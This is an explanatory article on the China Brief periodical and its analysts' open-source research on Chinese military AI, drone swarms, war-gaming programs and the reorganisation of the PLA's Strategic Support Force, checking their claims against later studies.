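# China Brief's analysts of Chinese military AI and their later careers

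## What China Brief is and how it covers the Chinese military

China Brief is a periodical on Chinese politics, economics and security that the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, publishes about every two weeks. Its authors write in English, mostly for officials, soldiers, scholars, journalists and business people, and rely mainly on what Chinese officials, officers, researchers and newspapers publish in Chinese. Research on a government or military that uses only publicly available material is usually called open-source analysis. In the 2010s, China Brief carried some of the early English-language writing on how the Chinese military intended to use artificial intelligence (AI), cyber forces and information operations, which are efforts to disrupt or sway an opponent through information.

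Peter Mattis, a former analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, edited China Brief from 2011 to 2013, according to the U.S. Congress' witness biography *Peter Mattis* (2019). Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who later studied Chinese military strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, edited it in 2014 and 2015. Elsa Kania contributed articles on military AI and quantum technology. John Costello, who studied China's cyber forces, also contributed and wrote with Kania on quantum technology.

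### The foundation and the editors

The Jamestown Foundation grew out of work with defectors from the Soviet bloc. William Geimer, an American lawyer, founded it in 1984 according to its *About Us* page, though a newer history page on its site gives 1983. Geimer worked with Arkady Shevchenko, a United Nations undersecretary general and the highest-ranking Soviet official ever to defect, whose memoir described Soviet diplomacy from the inside. The foundation also helped Ion Pacepa, once Romania's acting intelligence chief, with his memoir. By Jamestown's account, prosecutors at the trial of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu took key accusations from Pacepa's book word for word. Jamestown has since widened its coverage to the former Soviet states, China and terrorism. It still tries to find out how people inside closed systems talk to one another and to report this to American readers,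 but texts now provide much of the information that defectors once did.

China Brief has changed editors often. David Cohen, a journalist who had freelanced in Beijing, followed Mattis and served in 2013 and 2014, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *David Cohen* page. Official biographies of his successor, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, name the post without the years, including *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga* (2024) from USCC, the congressional commission on US-China security, so his dates have to be inferred from the issues. He and Cohen signed the opening article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* of 10 September 2014 as "incoming and outgoing editors". He was still editor in the issue of 2 July 2015, but Peter Wood had the job by October 2015, so Beauchamp-Mustafaga ran the periodical for roughly a year.

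Before becoming editor, Wood was a research associate at the Jamestown Foundation and co-signed the introduction to a special issue of *China Brief* in June 2015. He remained editor until 2018, according to the dates on the foundation's *Peter Wood* page. John Dotson was editor during the COVID-19 pandemic. Arran Hope is the current editor and works under Mattis, who returned in 2023 as Jamestown's president, according to the foundation's *About China Brief* page and staff biographies.

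Military technology was one of many subjects in China Brief. Its editors also write for it, usually the column "In a Fortnight" at the front of the issue, and can cover any subject. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Cohen's joint article in 2014 was about university entrance exams. The same issue had pieces on provincial coast guard ships and on Uyghur migrants in Southeast Asia.

### What an article must contain

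Authors today follow the Jamestown Foundation's *Submission Guide*. They first send a pitch of about 150 words that lists their main sources. A full article is about 2,000 words long and must be based on Chinese-language sources. It opens with a "news peg", an event from the two weeks before submission, and then states the argument in a sentence or two. The analysis follows, and the conclusion gives implications and, if possible, predictions.

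Jamestown's sourcing rules are fairly strict. It wants authors to link to official documents rather than news stories about them, print the Chinese characters after any translated quotation, and archive web pages that might disappear. Readers who know Chinese can therefore check both the source and the translation. The foundation publishes no policy recommendations, so an author may argue that Chinese engineers are developing drone swarms to overwhelm an aircraft carrier, but may not recommend what the US Navy should buy.

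Once the editors approve a pitch, the author writes a draft and revises it after the editors send it back with changes. The second version is usually the last, though the editor can ask for a third. The timetable includes no review by anyone outside the editorial team, so the process is closer to a magazine's than to an academic journal's. Jamestown pays a fee for each published article. These are the current rules, and the 2016 rules may have been different. For example, the current rules include a clause on text written by language models, which would not have been needed then.

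Jamestown says in the guide that its purpose is to give Americans and friendly countries an understanding of "our adversaries in their own words". On its older *About Us* page, it used a milder phrase, "societies that are critical to the United States". Jamestown also calls itself nonpartisan on its history page, which fits this purpose if the word means independent of the Democratic and Republican parties. It is open about not being neutral between Washington and Beijing. The Right Web project at the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, accused the foundation of advancing a neoconservative agenda.

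This outlook affects which topics China Brief covers. The editors prioritise submissions partly by their relevance to US policy, so an article about a Chinese programme that might threaten American ships has a better chance of being published than one about a programme that failed. A reader who judged the Chinese military by the mix of articles would probably overrate its most threatening technology, even if every article were accurate.

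### The military's own vocabulary

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and serves as China's military. Much of the analysis in China Brief depends on small changes in the PLA's official phrases. The most important phrase of the period was "informatization," the PLA's term for building its forces and operations around networks and information technology.

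M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist, traced the word through China's military strategy in the 2 July 2015 issue. In 1993, after watching the United States win the Gulf War, Chinese leaders told the PLA to prepare for "local wars" under high-technology conditions. In 2004 they changed this to local wars "under the conditions of informationization" (a variant spelling). A defence white paper of May 2015 dropped four Chinese characters from the phrase, making the goal "winning informationized local wars". A researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science explained the change in the Chinese press, saying that information had been an important condition of war and now played the dominant role.

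Fravel then tried to date the decision, which the leadership had not announced. He found the new phrase only 50 times in the PLA's newspaper, 38 of them since mid-August 2014, and concluded that the change probably came that summer. The count is decent evidence of when the official language shifted, but not of whether any unit trained differently as a result. Much open-source work on the PLA has the same limit.

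Intelligentization is the PLA's term for the stage after informatization, in which AI and autonomous systems shape how war is fought. Military-civil fusion is China's national policy of sharing technology, people and money between civilian and military bodies. Wood gave an early example in the same July 2015 issue, writing that China was about to introduce technical standards that would make new civilian ships fit for military use. The policy matters for AI because companies and universities do much of the research.

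### How the Third Offset brought in AI

AI entered China Brief's military coverage largely through an American programme. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US secretary of defense, announced what became the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to keep a military lead through new technology, including AI and autonomy. American planners counted nuclear weapons as the first "offset" to larger Soviet forces in the Cold War, and precision weapons and stealth aircraft as the second.

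In *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (October 2016), Wood reviewed what PLA academics and defence researchers had published about the strategy. Two instructors at air force academies thought the Americans would struggle to fund the programme and to keep an edge when technology spreads so easily. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy, saw "Cold War thinking" in it. Wood pointed out in a note that the journal that published Ye's article belongs to an institute of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

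Three researchers at a state aerospace company gave a more technical explanation. They thought Russian jamming of Ukrainian satellite navigation had pushed the Americans towards "more intelligent" systems. Wood's article printed the Chinese word 智能化 beside that phrase and used it to describe what the Americans were doing. Nine months later, Kania translated the same word in China Brief as "intelligentization" and used it for the PLA's own expectations of future war.

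Wood wrote one sentence about AI itself, saying that Chinese civilian and military bodies were investing heavily in it, sometimes with Western companies. His only source was a report in the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. This is thin, but Wood presented his article only as an "initial overview" and asked for a more thorough study of authoritative Chinese publications.

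Jamestown later gathered Wood's article with related ones on a page titled *China & the Third Offset*. The seven articles are only loosely connected. One dates from 2010, four years before Hagel's announcement, and another, on hypersonic missiles, appeared six months before Wood's. Four are about quantum technology, and only Kania's July 2017 article on drone swarms has AI near its centre. Kania wrote or co-wrote four of the seven, so by 2017 one contributor was doing much of the thorough study Wood had asked for.

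Articles about "Chinese responses" to the American Third Offset make it easy to mistake every Chinese project for a reply to Washington. Wood was aware of this, and warned that Chinese strategists often avoid copying the United States and look for ways to undercut American strengths, for example with anti-ship missiles.

### The issue of 5 December 2016

One issue from that winter shows how the periodical worked. Wood opened it with the Jamestown Foundation's *In a Fortnight* (2016), a column on the first year of a large PLA reorganisation that had created, among other bodies, the Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. Official editorials kept telling the PLA to "cast off" old ideas about the dominance of the ground forces. Wood took the repetition as a sign that the ground forces were resisting. Readers of party newspapers often make this inference, because editors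 seldom keep repeating an order that everyone already obeys. He also quoted the PLA's target for 2020 as "major progress" in informatization. In October he had described the target as full informatization, which is much harder to achieve, so anyone judging whether the PLA kept to its schedule needs the December wording.

The next article, by Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer and former attaché in Beijing, was about Chinese peacekeepers. Foreign newspapers had made much of China's contribution to United Nations missions. Blasko counted 2,639 Chinese personnel among just over 100,000, which put China twelfth among contributing countries, and concluded that Beijing had won a lot of good publicity for a small commitment. His article is useful evidence against the worry about slant, because it shows that China Brief's writers could choose topics that mattered to Washington without making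 China look stronger than it was.

Mattis wrote on military intelligence, working mostly from PLA textbooks and reference works. The definition he found most often in them goes back to Qian Xuesen, the US-trained scientist who led China's rocket programme, who defined intelligence as the knowledge someone needs to solve a specific problem. Intelligence officers must therefore select at every step, from what they collect to what they pass on to a commander. New satellites, radars and drones were making this harder by flooding headquarters with data. Mattis noticed that Chinese writers treated the overload as a matter of judgement and organisation, while Americans more often discussed it as a matter of processing. He still thought the Chinese texts' reasoning suggested a need to automate the handling of information, especially at the tactical level, because people could not keep up unaided,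 though he did not mention AI. Textbooks are evidence of what officers learn, which may differ from what their units can do, and Mattis himself attributed the PLA's difficulty to its organisation rather than its ideas.

Kania and Costello's article was the first of two on quantum technology. They began with Micius, the world's first quantum satellite, which China had launched that August, and traced the programme behind it through five-year plans, research ministry notices and Xi Jinping's visits to laboratories. They found that the leaks by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, had made the work more urgent by showing Chinese leaders the extent of American spying. One Chinese news report named Snowden as one of the two people who had most advanced the field in China. Kania and Costello wrote, with caveats, that China could overtake the United States to become the first "quantum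 power", but they also quoted the leading Chinese physicist Pan Jianwei's estimate that a fully programmable quantum computer might take 30 to 50 years.

Neither article fully meets today's guide. Mattis adapted his from a conference talk and a book chapter, and Jamestown now forbids authors to reuse even their own passages. The quantum article appeared nearly four months after the Micius launch, well past the current limit of two weeks. But it seems to meet the guide's sourcing requirements, with a bracketed reference to the state news agency Xinhua, a ministry or a PLA newspaper after most factual claims.

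Despite their good sourcing, Kania and Costello wrongly wrote, in a table that explains the physics, that a change to one entangled particle is copied in its partner, and they listed secure long-distance communication as the benefit. Measurements on entangled particles give correlated results, but nobody can send a message by altering one of them. The error has little effect on their account of Chinese policy and spending, which strong documents support. It matters more for their claims about what the technology would do in war. They made those claims in the second part, published on 21 December, which covered quantum computers that might break encryption and a radar that might detect stealth aircraft.

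## Elsa Kania's evidence from weapons tests, research funding and war games

Kania wrote for China Brief about cyber strategy, women in the PLA, gene editing and quantum technology. Judging by the titles on the Jamestown Foundation's *Elsa Kania* page, only three of her articles were mainly about AI. One was about AI in US-China relations as a whole, and the other two were about the PLA's drone swarms and war games. Those two were part of a larger argument she was developing in the same years, that AI could let the Chinese military overtake the American one.

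### Counting drones

A drone swarm is a group of aircraft that coordinate among themselves, so nobody has to steer each one. *Swarms at War*, which Kania published in China Brief in July 2017, illustrates her method well because she drew on company announcements, military newspapers, funding notices and patents to study this one subject.

Her main evidence was two drone tests by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company. In November 2016 CETC announced that it had flown 67 small fixed-wing drones together, with Tsinghua University and a private firm as partners. CETC said the drones controlled themselves and communicated over a network with no central point, which would make the group hard to disable by shooting down a leader. In June 2017 CETC launched 119 drones from catapults and flew them in complex formations.

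Kania took these facts from CETC itself, Xinhua and a PLA website. These sources are decent evidence that the flights happened and that Chinese officials wanted them known, but much weaker evidence of how far the drones made their own decisions. Kania cites no outside observer who saw what the drones did when some of them crashed or when someone jammed their radios.

The most warlike scene was an animation, shown in Chinese media, of a swarm hunting down a missile launcher and diving into it. Kania says it was computer-generated, but uses it to illustrate her statement that such swarms could carry out reconnaissance, strikes and jamming. She reports no test in which the real drones attacked anything.

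She also mentions a show in Guangzhou, reported in February 2017, at which a private company flew 1,000 drones. She warns that the display's sophistication and its connection to the military were unclear. She was right, and the same caution applies to the CETC tests. A company can fly a thousand drones along preplanned routes, so the number of aircraft is a poor measure of a swarm's intelligence.

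Kania went further, writing that the Chinese tests had "seemingly deliberately followed" American tests with larger ones. She may well have been right, but she gave no dates or numbers for the American tests, so readers could not check the pattern. Near the start of the article she had admitted that secrecy and a lack of information made it difficult to compare the two countries' progress, and that caveat is a better guide to her evidence than the remark about records.

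### Funding notices and patents

Kania used research funding as evidence of the PLA's own intentions. In August 2016 the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, issued guidelines for early-stage research. The topics included "bee swarm" drones and how they would form networks, work out their positions and resist jamming. A defence laboratory fund had also committed money to managing swarms with deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, and to controlling manned and unmanned aircraft together.

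These are the strongest documents in the article because they show, as an air show cannot, that a PLA body had listed swarms as a research topic and was ready to pay for the work. But a call for research describes what the buyer does not yet have, and the request for anti-jamming technology suggests that jamming was still an open problem. Kania did not give funding amounts, and she called the PLA's research on a number of these topics "relatively nascent".

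She also searched patents and published research, and listed seven companies and universities that appeared to be working on swarms. In a note, she wrote that the list was based on available patents and probably incomplete, and that further details were "available upon request". She identified no individual patent there, and because of a numbering error, the reference in the text leads to the wrong note. This gives readers unusually little to check for a periodical with such an emphasis on sources. A patent is also evidence only that someone claimed a method, not that the method works.

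Kania's most alarming claim in the article was that swarms could overwhelm the defences of valuable targets, "including perhaps U.S. fighter jets or aircraft carriers". They would do this through saturation attacks, which send more weapons at once than the defender can stop. Four months later she had found an exhibit at China's Military Museum that depicted a swarm attacking a carrier. The exhibit is good evidence that people in the Chinese military imagined such an attack, but not that they had a weapon capable of it.

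Kania was right about where the money was going. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reports that the PLA had invested heavily in AI-enabled drones and swarming before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### War games in place of wars

The PLA last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. In China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* (April 2019), Kania described intense concern in China about "peace disease", the loss of fighting ability during a long peace. Anti-piracy patrols and peacekeeping do little to prepare the PLA for a war against a major power. It was therefore trying to make its exercises more realistic, using virtual reality for training and psychological conditioning, and playing more war games.

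Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University led much of the work on computer war games and was exploring how to add AI to them, partly to give officers a better simulated enemy. Kania traced some of the enthusiasm for AI to AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. PLA strategists took its victories to mean that a machine could devise better tactics than a person in a game that resembles war.

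In September 2017, at a forum hosted by the National Defense University, a program called Prophet 1.0 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences beat human teams by seven games to one. It won again that December, three to one. In April 2018 an "AI commander" called Xiao Yi reportedly beat players from the Academy and Tsinghua University six to two, in a competition organised by a state rocket research academy. Later in 2018 universities, institutes and companies entered programs in another competition, where the programs played each other as well as people.

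The three scores cover only 20 games. Kania did not explain the rules or what each side could see, so readers cannot tell whether the programs planned better or just handled many units faster. The early scenarios were also fairly simple land battles. At least in April 2018, the opponents came from a research academy and a university, so beating them does not show that the programs could beat experienced commanders.

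Kania was cautious about most of this evidence. She treated Prophet as a proof of concept, wrote that moving from games to real combat would "inevitably prove challenging", and asked whether the PLA might overestimate what it was learning. She thought the games were valuable partly because they produced data for training better programs. She was right, but a program trained on a game also learns any mistakes its designers made about real weapons or soldiers.

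Kania was less careful when she wrote that the PLA appeared to be doing this on a greater scale than the United States. As with her comparison of drone tests, she gave no American figures to support the claim.

The PLA has since found another substitute for its own combat experience in the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) describes how the PLA studies that war and applies the lessons to training, procurement and hardware.

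### The argument in Battlefield Singularity

Kania made the full argument in November 2017 in *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence and technology. Much of its section on swarms repeats the China Brief article almost word for word. However, in July she had written that CETC's efforts appeared to be "the most advanced" in China, and in November she called them the "most prominent". The later wording is better because she could observe only their publicity.

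Some material appeared in the report before it appeared in China Brief. The report included Prophet's seven-to-one win about a year and a half before Kania described it in China Brief. She had also used the word "intelligentization" in testimony to the congressional commission on US-China security in February 2017, so China Brief was one of several places where she was developing the same ideas.

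Kania's thesis begins with the PLA leaders' fear that AI would open another "generational gap" with the United States. The PLA had struggled to keep up when computers and networks transformed warfare. But its leaders also saw a chance to "overtake on a bend," a Chinese phrase taken from driving, because the United States had no decisive lead in AI. The PLA would look for new ways of fighting with AI rather than follow the American path.

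Kania thought this might mark a change in Chinese strategy. Since the 1990s the PLA had concentrated on weapons that exploited weak points in American forces, but with AI it could compete to innovate first. State funding, plentiful data, many potential engineers and military-civil fusion might all help. Kania concluded that the United States should recognise the PLA as "a true peer competitor". The report's title refers to a battlefield "singularity" that some Chinese writers expected, when combat would become too fast for human decisions.

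Almost all of this is conditional. Kania wrote that China "may possess the potential" to equal or surpass the United States. She described the PLA as still speculating and experimenting, apparently without a formal AI strategy, and noticed a tendency in it towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI. Her caution was fair to the evidence, but it makes her thesis hard to test, because almost no outcome could disprove a claim about potential. It is more useful to ask whether the obstacles she named have gone away and whether the PLA has fielded what it planned. By 2021, she was still arguing in her academic work that the PLA sought to overtake the US military, though she acknowledged that some Chinese military writers were more sceptical.

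### Talent, data and organisation

The first obstacle was a shortage of talent. Kania cited LinkedIn figures from early 2017 showing about 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China. The figures probably undercounted China, where fewer people used LinkedIn, but China's own AI plan also stressed the need to train and recruit experts.

Kania thought the PLA might struggle to collect and share the data that military algorithms need, such as data on submarines and radar signals. China was on track to hold a fifth of the world's data by 2020, which many people saw as a great advantage, but data such as shopping records would not help the military much.

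The PLA's hardest problem was organisation. Its commanders tended to keep decisions at the top, and new communications technology had made this worse by letting senior officers bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves. Kania saw that AI could appeal to leaders who did not trust their subordinates, but that distrust, along with poor training, could prevent them from using it well.

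More than eight years later, all three problems remained. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025, for the RAND paper *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese researchers complained of too little real-world data, especially underwater and in complex air combat, and proposed filling the gap with synthetic data. They also worried that officers did not understand AI well enough to use its advice. The PLA had already complained about the "five incapables", things its officers often struggle to do, such as judging a situation or making a decision on their own.

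The evidence on organisation is more recent. In *Peace Disease*, a November report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) draw partly on interviews with military operators from six countries or territories who had dealt directly with the PLA. They expect the PLA to struggle with joint operations and with "dynamic targeting", which means finding and hitting unplanned targets. They also point to the split between military commanders and political commissars, and to corruption that includes falsified training certificates. Citing the same report, Ma (2026) adds in a Fortune article, *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, that exercises are often scripted and that one mistake can end a career.

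These findings matter for AI because Wang and colleagues consider exercises the best source, after combat, of the data that the PLA lacks. If officers script the exercises and falsify the results, a program trained on them will learn from unrealistically successful battles. This is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which has measured the effect.

Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the PLA because they thought most studies concentrated on its strengths. They also call China a formidable military challenge and say the PLA has improved in almost every area. Tirk (2026) notes in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* that specialists still disagree about how well the PLA would fight.

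### What the PLA has asked for and what it has fielded

Procurement notices are a better test of Kania's thesis than journal articles, because the buyer intends to spend money on what they request. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

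The requests match Kania's 2017 list of likely uses quite closely. The PLA wanted AI to help commanders make decisions, combine data from different sensors, defend networks and shape opinion. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the requests seem aimed at companies outside the traditional defence industry, as Kania expected under military-civil fusion. The PLA also wanted advanced American-designed chips, and Kania had written in 2017 that China lagged in AI chips.

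But most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues found none for a major weapons system. They interpret this as experimentation and prototyping. Kania had described the PLA's work in nearly the same words in 2017, though by 2023 the PLA was experimenting on a much larger scale than she had been able to document.

The study covers no classified purchases and mostly leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so it has little on swarms. Its authors give no references for individual requests because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. Readers therefore have to trust their account, which China Brief's sourcing rules are meant to make unnecessary.

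There is much less evidence of AI in actual use. Wang and colleagues' examples include a reorganisation of the PLA's information forces and the parade of September 2025, in which "unmanned intelligent" units took part. Chinese newspapers also reported that the organisers had used simulations to rehearse the parade and AI to keep track of equipment. A parade is better evidence than a computer animation because it shows that the machines exist, but it reveals little about how they would perform under enemy jamming and fire.

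Some of the progress may come in logistics. In 2017 Kania thought AI would be useful for supply and maintenance, but found that the PLA gave these less attention than other uses of AI. Official Chinese media now often write about AI in logistics. Commercial technology for warehouses and self-driving vehicles could help, and it does not depend on scarce combat data.

The PLA went on to pursue most of what Kania said it would. Nobody has shown from public sources that these efforts have put it ahead of the United States.

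### Who makes the final decision

Kania's most disputable remark was that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take people "out of the loop" if this brought an advantage. A machine would then act without a person approving each decision, or supervising and able to step in. Some Chinese writers expected the speed of combat to require this, and Kania had found relatively little discussion in the PLA of the legal and ethical objections that made Americans cautious.

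Kania gave a good argument against this in the same report. Commanders who dislike delegating to junior officers may be just as reluctant to delegate to machines. She thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, offers a way to check the remark. He searched more than 145,000 articles from PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, for language that leaves the final decision or the responsibility with a human commander. The number of articles that used such language in connection with AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the increase came from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, which rose from 967 articles to 2,513, but the number of articles using this language grew somewhat faster.

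This counts against the idea that the PLA is indifferent to the question, although the figures begin just after Kania's report and measure official language rather than the design of weapons. Lim treats them as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, not of what its officers believe. Repeating that the commander decides is also different from studying how a commander might lose control. The publications in the RAND review discussed false outputs, enemy deception and errors that no human would make, but contained little about AI acting beyond human control or the risk of escalation. Kania's remark was too strong if it meant that the PLA cared little for human authority. It is more accurate as a description of which dangers Chinese military writers discuss in public.

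Later events and research support her point about distrust of officers. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who according to Lim were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. He attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi Jinping's doubts about his own commanders. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA values decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Kania warned in 2017 that such systems may need more skilled people to run them, and the purges have removed some of the most experienced officers.

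## Evidence from military reorganisation and doctrine: Costello, Mattis and Beauchamp-Mustafaga

Costello, Mattis and Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote mainly about cyber forces, space, intelligence and influence operations, and seldom about AI. Their work still matters for military AI. A program that picks out warships in satellite images needs the images, a network to carry the result and a commander who can act on it. Different parts of the PLA control these, and much of the three writers' work helps to establish which part controls what. Kania had warned that the PLA might struggle to share its military data, and Costello's articles show which parts of the PLA would have to share it with one another.

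### A forecast from press interviews

Xi Jinping inaugurated the Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015 as the PLA's organisation for space, cyber and electronic warfare (which includes jamming enemy radars and radios). He called it a "new-type combat force" and gave few other details.

Costello tried to fill the gap five weeks later with China Brief's *The Strategic Support Force*. He began with what Chinese officers and military experts had told the press. Song Zhongping, a former missile officer, described separate troops for space, cyber and electronic warfare. Costello gave more weight to Yin Zhuo, a rear admiral who sat on two military committees for cybersecurity. Yin said the new force's tasks included tracking targets, running reconnaissance and navigation satellites, and attacking and defending computer networks.

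Costello found that most of the offices already doing this work were in the PLA's General Staff Department. Its Third Department intercepted communications and spied on foreign networks. The Fourth Department jammed radars and attacked networks, the Informatization Department ran military communications, and the Second Department handled intelligence, including spy satellites and long-range drones. He expected most of this to move to the new force.

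The reasoning was sensible, but he had no document showing a unit moving. Yin's committee posts gave him a good chance of knowing the plans, but they don't prove that he did.

### Tracing the units

By December Costello had better evidence. In an update with the same main title, *The Strategic Support Force*, Costello (2016) tracked units through newspapers, university notices and procurement records. The head of the bureau that ran the PLA's spy satellites had moved to the new force, so the bureau had probably moved too. The 56th and 58th research institutes, which had done technical work for the Third Department, also now appeared under the Strategic Support Force, whereas the 61st, which had worked for the Informatization Department, had gone to the Central Military Commission's equipment department.

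This led him to correct himself and say that the Informatization Department had mostly stayed under the Commission, as had the Second Department, except for its satellite bureau. He speculated that the Commission might turn its communications units into a "Joint Information Support Force". He also thought the Strategic Support Force might get a separate headquarters for electronic warfare, but it never did.

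In February 2016, Costello predicted that the PLA would move its main communications base into the Strategic Support Force, but he withdrew the prediction that December. According to Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, the PLA made this move between 2017 and 2019. In April 2024, it created an independent Information Support Force, probably from the same units and with nearly the name Costello had suggested.

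Costello developed his method with Joe McReynolds, another specialist on Chinese cyber forces. *China's Strategic Support Force* (Costello and McReynolds 2018), their study for the US National Defense University, drew on hundreds of tenders, contracts, articles and research papers. They had noticed that the PLA mostly moved whole organisations and renamed them, which they called a "bricks, not clay" approach. Addresses, phone numbers and key staff stayed the same, so if one address appeared under an old name and later under a new one, both names probably belonged to the same unit. The PLA also hides its units in public documents behind five-digit cover numbers. It had given the new force the block from 32001 to 32099, so any tender with a number in that block could be traced to the force.

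Costello and McReynolds could fully confirm the transfer of only three of the Third Department's 12 bureaus. They judged that the others had probably moved too, and attributed the missing confirmation to gaps in the public record. They also assumed that most units had kept their old roles, which was a safer assumption in 2018 than it would be today.

In *China's Strategic Support Force*, his February testimony to the congressional commission on US-China security, Costello (2018) cites a technical paper on preparing battlefield data for "intelligent analysis". He cited it because one author gave an affiliation with the Fifth Bureau of the Strategic Support Force's "Third Department", which suggested that the old department survived inside the new force. The paper is also a slight sign that someone in the bureau was working on automated analysis, though a research topic is poor evidence of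 what the bureau had in service.

Kania helped with the December 2016 article, and Costello wrote that it "would have been impossible without her efforts". In 2021 the two published a study of the force in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. They argued that the force would be integral to any war the PLA fought and might become "a critical force for innovation", according to the summary in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021), a web page about her publications.

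Other analysts relied on this work early. The Jamestown Foundation's *The People’s Liberation Army Strategic Support Force Update 2019* (2019) cites six sources for its general picture of the force, including two China Brief articles from 2016 and the National Defense University study. Later accounts that agree with Costello may therefore be repeating his claims, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

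### Whether the PLA meant the force to last

On 19 April 2024 the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force and split it into an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force. China Brief published *Planned Obsolescence* soon afterwards. The Jamestown Foundation's page on John Costello lists it among his articles, and Wuthnow credits its argument to Costello and McReynolds.

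They argued that the force had probably been a temporary "holding company", in which scattered units could mature until they were ready to stand alone. They pointed to oddities in its structure. In the PLA, an organisation's grade determines whom it can command, yet the force's staff department had the same grade as the space and cyber departments it was supposed to direct. The force also ran operations itself, although the reforms had given operations to five regional theatre commands and left the services to train and equip troops. Its space and cyber branches stayed largely separate. The PLA could have fixed these problems in a smaller reorganisation between 2017 and 2019, but instead it built up each branch separately.

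Wuthnow disagrees, because he knows of no other case in which the PLA set up a major headquarters as a temporary arrangement, and he thinks Xi's remarks at the founding showed that Xi hoped it would thrive for a long time. The PLA's joint logistics force, created in 2016, developed without a parent organisation. Costello and McReynolds had also suggested that corruption might have hastened the end of the Strategic Support Force. Wuthnow doubts this too, partly because its last commander disappeared for a while in 2023 but resurfaced without being charged. He thinks the PLA dissolved the force because it had become a bureaucratic nuisance, an extra layer of management that did little to coordinate the units below it.

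The "temporary" theory predates the separation of the force's branches. In 2018 Costello and McReynolds wrote that the arrangement might be transitional and that the PLA might later create something like the US military's functional commands, which provide services such as cyber operations to every region. But they treated this as one possibility among several, and they also wrote that the force's structure was "first and foremost" meant to create synergies between different kinds of information warfare. If that was its purpose, separating the branches looks more like a failure than a plan, and Wuthnow's explanation is the simpler one. The PLA has not given a reason for the separation.

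The two sides agree that for eight years one organisation held most of the PLA's space and cyber data, and that outsiders saw little sign that its branches worked together. This matters more for AI than the point on which they disagree.

### Who holds the data

Costello and McReynolds described how the Strategic Support Force's satellites and ground stations could record images, heat, and radar and radio emissions. With enough records of the same type of ship or aircraft, analysts can work out a signature for recognising that type. A program that identifies targets would need labelled examples of much the same kind. The PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's long-range missiles, depended on the Strategic Support Force to find targets, guide the weapons and assess the damage.

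The table shows where the main functions went. It follows Costello and McReynolds for the years up to 2018, and Wuthnow and Costello's later articles for the rest.

| Function | Before 2016 | 2016 to 2024 | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and space tracking | General Armament and General Staff departments | Strategic Support Force, space branch | Aerospace Force |
| Interception and network spying | Third Department | Strategic Support Force, cyber branch | Cyberspace Force |
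| Strategic jamming and network attack | Fourth Department | Strategic Support Force, cyber branch | Cyberspace Force |
| Communications networks | Informatization Department | Joint Staff Department, then Strategic Support Force | Information Support Force |
| Maps and satellite navigation | General Staff Department | Strategic Support Force, space branch | Information Support Force |

Costello (2025), in *The Cyberspace Force*, drew on thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and other public sources. He found that five regional "technical reconnaissance bases", each roughly matched to a theatre command, had absorbed interception units from the navy, the air force and the old military regions. In 2016 he had thought such units remained outside the Strategic Support Force. He now found that the force had split the navy's two interception bureaus along the new theatre boundaries,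 so "bricks, not clay" described only the first stage of reform well.

Costello wrote that the new bases "at least hypothetically" made it easier to combine intelligence. He was less cautious about the Cyberspace Operations Base, which runs offensive cyber operations, and called it "likely a critical factor" in the growing skill of the PLA's hackers. He gave no direct evidence for this. He also wrote that the change in the hackers' behaviour broadly coincided with a 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama on restraining cyber operations, so the timing alone cannot distinguish the effect of the base from that of the agreement.

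In China Brief's *PLA Military Aerospace Force*, also from 2025, Costello described a new unit, Base 37, which tracks foreign satellites and warns of missile launches. It took over some large radars from the air force, but the air force kept other sensors, and analysts saw a risk that the two would run parallel radar networks. A program trained on one service's radar data might then never receive the other's.

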